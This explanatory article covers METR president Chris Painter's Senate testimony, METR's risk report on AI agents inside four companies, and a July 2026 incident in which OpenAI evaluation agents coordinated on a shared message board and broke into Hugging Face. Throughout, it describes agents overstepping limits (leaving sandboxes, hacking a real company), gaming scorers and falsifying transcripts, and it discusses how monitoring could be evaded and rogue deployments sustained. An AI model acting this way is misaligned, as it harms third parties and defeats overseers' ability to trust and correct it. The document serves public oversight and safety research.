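# METR president Chris Painter's Senate testimony on the OpenAI and Hugging Face agent incident

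## The testimony in brief, and the terms needed to follow it

On September 30, 2026, Chris Painter testified before a United States Senate subcommittee about AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line. Painter is president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, part of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, held the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, similar behaviour across the AI industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents.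 OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing, and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Painter comes first on the witness list in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026). Four others testified with him: the head of a second organisation that tests AI models, a law professor, an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm, and a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI. Painter wanted more public disclosure about what the most advanced models can do and the incidents they cause, according to the short summary in Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

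### METR and its president

METR (pronounced "meter") began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, Beth Barnes founded it, and it took its current name in 2023. For most of its history, METR measured capability, meaning what an agent can do on a computer, from making a small code fix to doing AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. The hearing was mostly about this newer work.

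METR gets nearly all of its funding from donations. The donors it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its earlier position on employees was less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes had described METR as open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

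METR does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models. After the July attack, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the three took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their standard policy, and estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of free model access. They needed it to search more records than three people could have read. Barnes herself listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. The access does not fund anyone's salary, but an evaluator that cannot do its job without a company's models and records has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR discloses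 in each company assessment any conflicts it could not remove.

Painter's own job is close to this tension. According to METR, he leads its dealings with governments and AI labs, and he has helped shape the labs' frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models grow more capable. He also works to expand METR's outside risk assessments. Before METR, he was a fellow at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and before that he worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology. He negotiates access with the companies he described to the senators, which gives him unusual knowledge of them but is also a reason to check the evidence for each of his claims.

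### What a Senate witness writes, says and swears to

A witness at a Senate hearing usually testifies in three forms, the first of which is a written statement. Most committees must receive it at least a day before the hearing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains, and individual committees commonly set a deadline of 24 to 72 hours before. The chair and ranking member can waive the deadline, for instance for a witness invited at short notice. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, so it can include footnotes, numbers and qualifications. METR published Painter's statement in full on the day of the hearing.

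At the hearing, the witness gives a much shorter spoken version of the written testimony. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, prints the text of his "five minute talk", which is under a thousand words, alongside a link to his full written testimony in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

Senators then question the witnesses. Committee staff often draft the questions, and some committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Witnesses improvise their answers, which can be very short. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it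 had already happened. He went on to explain, but such a short reply is easily quoted without its explanation. Senators may also send further questions after the hearing, which witnesses answer in writing.

It matters which of these forms a statement comes from. Liu, summarising what Painter told the senators, writes that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, while Wijk and colleagues write of tens of thousands. Painter may have counted only some of the runs, or a qualifier may have been lost between the written text and the news report. Where the spoken and written versions differ, the written one is usually more reliable because its author had time to check it.

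Painter and the other four witnesses testified under oath. A photograph in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) shows them being sworn in. Any senator may put a witness under oath, but most committees rarely do so at hearings about possible legislation. The Congressional Research Service notes that sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. A witness under oath who wilfully says something false about a material point commits perjury, a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. A separate statute punishes knowingly false statements in a congressional investigation, even when they are not made under oath.

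The oath requires only honesty, so a witness who repeats a mistaken estimate in good faith breaks no law, and stating a claim under oath does not establish it as fact. Testimony creates no duty for OpenAI or any other company, and the subcommittee can act on it or ignore it. It puts information on a public record that senators can later use to draft laws or open inquiries. Senate rules require the committee to post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, and the printed record may also include the written statements and the answers to follow-up questions.

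### How engineers test an agent

The July attack began during an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A small invented example will introduce the parts of such a test.

Suppose engineers want to know whether an agent can break into a badly written bookkeeping program. They install the program on a computer and store a file behind it that outsiders should not be able to open. The file contains a random string, such as "heron-4471". The engineers tell the agent that the program mishandles customer names that are too long, and instruct it to use this fault to access the file and submit the string. The instructions forbid any other method.

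The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It can type commands and reach the bookkeeping program, but it should not be able to reach anything else, including the internet and any other agents taking the same test. The sandbox is partly for safety, since the agent is practising breaking into software, and partly to keep the measurement meaningful. If the agent could look up the answer, the engineers would learn little about its skill from a pass.

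The string "heron-4471" is the flag. Wijk and colleagues define a flag as arbitrary data that an AI must retrieve to prove that it has hacked into the system protecting that data. The flag only has to be hard to guess, so that an agent that has it has presumably been inside the system.

A program called the scorer marks the agent's answer, because developers run these tests by the thousand and cannot have a person mark each one. The simplest scorer checks only whether the answer matches the flag. A stricter scorer would also check how the agent reached that answer, which requires the transcript of the run. The transcript records every command the agent typed, what the computer returned, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In the example, the chain of thought might include a line such as "the long name crashes the program but does not open the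 file, so try a different length".

An agent's chain of thought often shows what its commands leave unclear. Suppose two agents run the same command to open a folder of backups. One is looking for the program's manual, while the other has just written that the folder is off limits and that the scorer will not notice. Only the reasoning shows that the second agent knew it was breaking a rule. However, most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

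### Why an agent cheats

Now suppose one of the engineers accidentally leaves a backup copy of the secret file in a folder the agent can read. The agent finds the copy, submits "heron-4471" and passes. It has cheated, meaning it got a passing score by a route the test's makers did not intend. The simple scorer checks only the flag, so it cannot detect the cheating.

| How the run ends | Result from the simple scorer | Is this what the engineers wanted? |
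|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in through the fault and hands in the flag | Pass | Yes |
| The agent copies the flag from the forgotten backup | Pass | No |
| The agent correctly reports that the fault gives no way in | Fail | Yes |
| The agent runs out of time | Fail | No |

The problem is in the second and third rows, where the score does not match what the engineers wanted. This would do little harm if developers only read the scores, but they also use tasks and scorers of this kind to train models. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and after each round the developer's software adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely.

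Suppose an agent that tries the intended fault in the hard bookkeeping task succeeds once in 20 attempts, while one that looks for stray copies succeeds once in two. Out of 1,000 practice runs, half of each kind, there would be 25 honest passes and 250 dishonest ones. The training software treats all 275 alike, so it would strengthen the habit of looking for copies ten times as often as that of working on the fault, and more than half of the runs in the next round would start with a search for copies. Nobody told the model to cheat, and it need not want a high score the way a student might. The habit can then carry over into a later evaluation, where a pass brings the model no reward.

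More generally, let *h* be the chance of passing by the intended route, *c* the chance that a shortcut yields the flag, and *d* the chance that the scorer notices the shortcut and fails the agent for it. Training on scores alone favours the shortcut whenever *c* × (1 − *d*) is greater than *h*. Developers can respond by closing shortcuts, which lowers *c*, or by using a stricter scorer, which raises *d*. But if passing depends on what the transcript shows, an agent that can make its transcript look innocent will pass more often than one that cannot, so training with a stricter scorer will also favour concealment. Developers also train models to be honest and follow instructions, which discourages both shortcuts and concealment, but they have to test each model to find out how strongly.

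When a task is impossible, *h* is zero, and any shortcut with even a slight chance of escaping notice beats the intended route. The bookkeeping task would be impossible if over-long names only made the program crash. If the task were part of training, every rewarded pass would then be a cheat. If it were part of an evaluation, an agent that behaved perfectly would try the fault, report that it only causes a crash, and fail.

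Test makers include impossible tasks by accident, because it can be hard to work out whether a flaw in a program really offers a way in. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard collection of test tasks). Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be broken into through the flaw named in the instructions. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

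## What METR had found across AI companies before July 2026

METR had been recording cases of cheating by AI models for more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2025, it found cheating by OpenAI's o3, partly by manually reading runs with suspiciously high scores. It had already noticed similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers usually call cheating that earns a higher score "reward hacking". METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it "a general phenomenon, not isolated to any one model or developer".

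Before Painter spoke to senators about patterns across the industry, METR published a much broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report*, on May 19, 2026. It covers February and March of that year and examines whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and whether they might try.

### How METR assessed four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' chains of thought and received nonpublic information about how staff used and monitored agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit best known for career advice. They later investigated the July attack at OpenAI.

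METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their nonpublic evidence METR could publish, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report. A company could also redact parts of its own appendix, or leave the project without any public record that it had taken part. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article from an advocacy group that wants Congress to require such assessments, points out both limits. Readers therefore cannot check all of the evidence behind METR's conclusions or know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

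METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas outside assessments usually cover a single model around the time of its release. It did so because a model that is harmless in one workplace can be dangerous in another, depending on what it has permission to do and who is watching. METR divided its assessment into means, motive and opportunity.

Means are the harmful actions an agent is capable of. METR tested these with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Motives are the reasons an agent might have to attempt such actions. To assess them, METR collected past incidents and considered what the companies' training methods rewarded, giving little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Opportunity is the chance that an attempt would succeed despite the company's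 safeguards. To assess it, METR relied on what the companies told it about their monitoring, on experiments with the models' reasoning, and on a hands-on test inside Anthropic.

Google reported that its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". AI agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict rules on human oversight of the agents' actions.

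### The 44 incidents

To study motive, METR collected 44 misalignment incidents, cases in which an AI agent knowingly acts against what its developer or user wants. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists them and scores each for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by leaving its sandbox or taking computing resources nobody had assigned to it. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user.

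In one incident, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished the job. In another, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its problem, then widened the margin of error it reported so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". An analysis of the model's internal activity during that run found signals associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Such signals are hard to interpret, but together with the agent's stated reasoning, they make it unlikely that the wider margin was an honest mistake.

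80,000 Hours describes a third case, which closely resembles the bookkeeping example. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the task required GPT-3.5. It then noted that the scorer tested only the output, searched online for a free model from someone else, and used that.

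Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. An incident could also involve deception alone, so the number with any deception may be higher. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
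| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

These numbers cannot be turned into a rate because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. The list also reflects how METR gathered the incidents. METR judged more than 100 solutions from its own evaluations to be cheating and kept the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched company documents, and METR included every incident with enough detail.

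Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its new models, and 13 incidents involve a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Companies that publish little about their agents' misbehaviour add little to the list, so Anthropic's large share does not mean that its agents behave worse than others. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, reports that, according to Anthropic, nearly all of the severe incidents with this model involved earlier internal versions. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about the final model, but they are more relevant to METR's question about what happens inside the companies.

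METR sorted the incidents into four severity tiers on each scale, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each incident more finely within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model, so its scores deserve some caution.

The list may also leave out the worst cases, because METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that the companies had not reported or had not caught. None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or to erase evidence from transcripts and other logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught every one of them. But an agent that had hidden its actions completely would not be on the list.

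### How often agents cheated on long tasks

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that cheating occurred in 16 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed on METR's hardest evaluation tasks, which would take a person eight hours or more. This is a minimum, since METR could count only the cheating it found.

An invented example shows why that last detail matters. If agents make 200 attempts at long tasks and pass 100, 16 of them by cheating, then cheating accounts for 16 percent of the passes but only 8 percent of the attempts. Agents may also have tried and failed to cheat in some of the 100 failed attempts, so the share of attempts in which they tried to cheat could be much higher than either figure.

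The percentage also depends on how hard the tasks are. If the engineers used harder tasks, honest passes might fall from 84 to 16. If successful cheats stayed at 16, cheating would then make up half of all passes, even though the agents cheated no more often than before.

Agents seem to try to cheat more often as tasks get harder. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, up from 7 percent for the previous model. The companies usually report much lower rates of cheating, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks.

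The 16 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a pass on a long task could not be accepted without checking in early 2026. It does not measure how often agents misbehaved in their daily work at the four companies, where tasks are usually possible and a person may look at the result.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

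Summaries of the report can blur this distinction. 80,000 Hours introduces the finding as one about models pursuing "their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute". Its fuller explanation, however, is that agents usually have a limited budget of computing power and may fail a task if they run out. Taking more can therefore help them pass, which is what training has rewarded.

The lack of power-seeking cases is only moderate evidence that the agents had no such motive. An agent seeking lasting power would have more reason to hide its motive than one trying to pass a test. But the agents METR studied were often clumsy at hiding things, so if many of them had been seeking power, someone would probably have noticed a few failed attempts.

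*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that models that cheat to finish a task would also undermine oversight to stay autonomous if they were capable enough. METR's evidence does not establish this. An agent whose only goal is to pass a task has no obvious reason to keep running afterward, however capable it becomes, and greater skill would also let it pass more tasks honestly. Such an agent is still dangerous, because it may break into a system that blocks its task. Anthropic later found this kind of recklessness in its own cybersecurity incidents.

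### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

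A minimal rogue deployment could look unremarkable. For example, a user might ask an agent to test 1,000 designs by morning but give it enough computing power for only 100. The agent might then start extra copies of itself on other company machines the user can access, without telling the user. To do this, it would need to get about as much computing power as its user could, set up the machines, and avoid being noticed by a user who wasn't watching closely. 80,000 Hours lists these three abilities as METR's reasons for thinking that agents at all four companies had the means to start such a deployment. Some of the 44 incidents were nearly as severe as what starting one would have required.

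Keeping a larger deployment running would be much harder, because the agent would have to get many things right in a row. It would need to understand who was watching, keep its access, coordinate its copies and leave records that would look consistent if anyone investigated. If an agent had to complete 20 such steps and had a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would complete all of them only about 12 percent of the time.

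METR found agents far less reliable than that at some of the skills involved. They did best where they could make many small attempts and quickly learn whether each one had worked, as in much of programming. On such software projects, they could finish work that would take a human expert days or weeks. Concealment rarely allows repeated attempts, since a single failure may lead to discovery. When agents tried to conceal their actions, they gave incoherent justifications or checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew attention to it.

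David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. He wrote down 16 strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that would not. When he tested whether Anthropic's best internal models could tell the two groups apart, they did little better than guessing.

Rein could defeat the monitoring with modest effort, but unlike the models, he could plan in private. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor could read it. METR judged that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do what he did.

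This is a fairly convincing case for early 2026, but Rein tested only Anthropic's monitoring. METR found that the quality of monitoring varied, so the result may not hold at the other three companies. The case also depends on models continuing to reason in writing and to be bad at strategy. Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long series of steps. An agent that got each of the 20 steps right 98% of the time would complete them all about two-thirds of the time. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", so it planned to repeat the assessment.

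METR had limited the report to harm that agents might intentionally cause within an AI company, so the report did not assess how likely a company's agents were to attack someone else.

### METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, METR published a shorter evaluation of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had more influence over the text this time, because its communications and legal team had to approve it before publication. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

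The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is above the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

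METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had also detected and reported cheating by the model, most of it fairly overt, because this suggested that the company could catch more dangerous behaviour too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts this with a finding by Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn heads. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was being tested. It may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without writing it down. In the second case, its chain of thought would be a less complete guide to what it knew, and the cheating that METR and OpenAI could see would be weaker evidence about any cheating they could not see.

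Less than two weeks after METR published these results, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that began breaking out of a test environment at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

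## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

### Warning signs in May and June

On June 26, the day METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents taking ExploitGym at OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services. The service supplied agents with software packages (ready-made code) and was one of the few things they could reach from inside their sandboxes.

Agents had been misusing this service since May. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training run on May 12 in which an agent could not get a file it needed and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By May 26, agents were also using the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI was training several research models in these weeks. One of them, which it never intended to release, was learning to be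 persistent and to work with other agents. About 95 percent of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on this model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI missed several chances to understand what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. The security team then found signs of the June 26 break-in and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not realise that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered.

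Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the new runs used a model trained while those routes were open.

### A message board for stuck agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. It left off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

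ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed no more than about 15 of the other 700 tasks there. The estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible implies more than 198 impossible tasks. The difference may be because models passed some of them in ways the benchmark's makers did not intend.

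The agent that started the main board had one of these tasks and named itself PHASEONE10841 after it. The flaw it was supposed to use could not lead to the flag, because the target program discarded the flaw's output. The agent worked this out, noticed that many other agents were using the same package service, and posted a request for ideas there on the evening of July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them wrote in its chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues later established from OpenAI's records that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

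Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Two separate inventions within a day suggest the idea came easily to these agents. OpenAI believes training made them more likely to do this, because some agents had improvised such channels in training and scored higher as a result.

### Why agents with the right answer kept going

Within an hour of the first message, an agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target program. Another agent, which had captured its own flag, later confirmed that the method gave the same flag. From then on, agents on the board could produce a correct flag even for an impossible task.

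The agents did not think submitting the flag they had worked out would be enough. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another. Some agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts. But OpenAI had not included that check. Its scorer was like the simple one in the bookkeeping example, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

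This mistake explains the agents' later behaviour. An agent with an impossible task had the flag but expected the scorer to reject it. It believed that to pass, it had to make the flag appear to have come from the intended flaw, and it needed to know what the scorer examined to do that convincingly. Many agents also expected the scorer to disqualify them because the flag was already in their transcripts, even if they later staged a convincing break-in. They called such agents "poisoned" and looked for ways to remove the evidence.

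OpenAI says all of this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score". The agents believed the scorer was strict, which stopped many of them from submitting a flag they had not earned. But instead of reporting that their tasks were impossible, they put their effort into concealment, much as they might after training with a stricter scorer. If they had known how the scorer really worked, many would probably have cheated quietly and finished, and OpenAI might have seen only suspiciously high scores.

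### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of research notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work to other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

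In most of this work, agents tried to do one of three things: replace the programs they had been told to break into with versions they could break into, alter the records of their own actions, or learn about the scorer or interfere with it. They made progress on all three, but the investigators did not find that any of these projects had produced a complete solution by July 13.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some set up personal mailboxes. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent them. The rules did not always work. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none answered. Others ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work.

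Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. In an early case, an agent agreed to try forcing its own computing environment to restart, announced the attempt, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. When another agent hesitated to run an experiment it had promised, a peer told it that the result would save hundreds of others, and the hesitant agent appears to have gone ahead.

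The agents sometimes described this as self-sacrifice, but many volunteers believed they were poisoned and so had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one of the riskier experiments on the scorer prepared to run it, then backed out minutes before submitting its answer because the danger to its own task seemed too great. Agents were more consistently generous with information, which they shared even when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and this habit probably carried over.

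The board also weakened one of METR's reasons for reassurance in May, that agents were too unreliable to complete a long series of steps. If a second agent can independently retry every step the first gets wrong, a 90 percent chance of success on each step becomes 99 percent, and the chance of completing all 20 steps in the earlier example rises from 12 percent to 82 percent. This works only if failed attempts go undetected, as they did for 11 days at OpenAI.

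### From a search for clues to an attack

On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained records of another AI model taking CyberGym, a related benchmark, and the agent thought they might be useful. It asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. For the rest of July 10, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and they sometimes got it.

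Early on July 11, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data, including credentials for the company's internal systems. Another agent repeated the technique and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent that went by JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, then became one of the attack's main coordinators. Less than 13 hours after first running commands there, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters, or groups of connected computers.

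About 700 agents took part in the attack. During its main wave, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first thought the agents wanted to steal answers. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' chains of thought, concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main interest of about 60 percent, and solutions or records were the main interest of about 30 percent.

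The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. The two motives also overlap, because a record of someone else's run might show how the scorer had treated it. But the investigators' explanation fits the circumstances better than simple theft of answers, because the agents could already produce any flag and many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. Some had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to the group.

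### When the attack began

Accounts of the attack give different starting dates because they count different activities. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, according to its own summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

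| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Exploring possible ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between servers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

The agents' outside base was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's service. The agents took control of the application and used it to reach other systems. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, so its reconstruction includes preparations that took place outside Hugging Face. More than a quarter of the actions date from July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

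Wijk and colleagues date the attack from July 11, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. This is consistent with a July 11 start, since about that much time passed between the first disclosure of data early that day and the last action in the log, on the afternoon of July 13.

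### What the agents knew, and whom they told

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they usually continued. One acknowledged that it was outside the task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation, although neither had any authority over Hugging Face's computers.

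A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI found some that recognised the activity on the board as hacking and left, and others that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent had obtained a key that could be used to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept investigating the company's systems.

The agents had odd ethical limits. One found that it could send email from the application on Modal and asked the board whether it should write politely to the owner of a private dataset. An agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. That agent was apparently 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first break-in.

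Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that there was no user to notify. The second reason was partly true, since no person was working alongside them in the evaluation. But the agents had spent days finding ways around technical obstacles, and none looked for a way to report what was happening. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as a proper authority.

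### False entries in the agents' records

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All of these were small tests that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some also expressed interest in deleting evidence that they had already seen the flag, but the investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded.

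In the 44 incidents METR had collected earlier, no agent had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its transcript. The agents in July did not manage to erase evidence either, but they went a step further by adding false evidence. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false output in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but a person reading those transcripts could not assume that every entry was genuine.

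The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. However, they gave some malicious files on Hugging Face harmless-sounding descriptions, which could have misled employees as well as software. They showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen those too. The chains of thought gave investigators a record of the agents' goals.

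### How the attack ended, and what it damaged

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including JAN183411 and other coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Agents were also losing interest because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, and seems to have lost interest when agents found no link.

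The remaining agents still did much of the damage. Later on July 12, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file related to CyberGym. Early on July 13, they copied source code from private repositories. Hugging Face locked them out that day. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and waited for the service to recover. One posted a notice on the board so that others would not waste their time.

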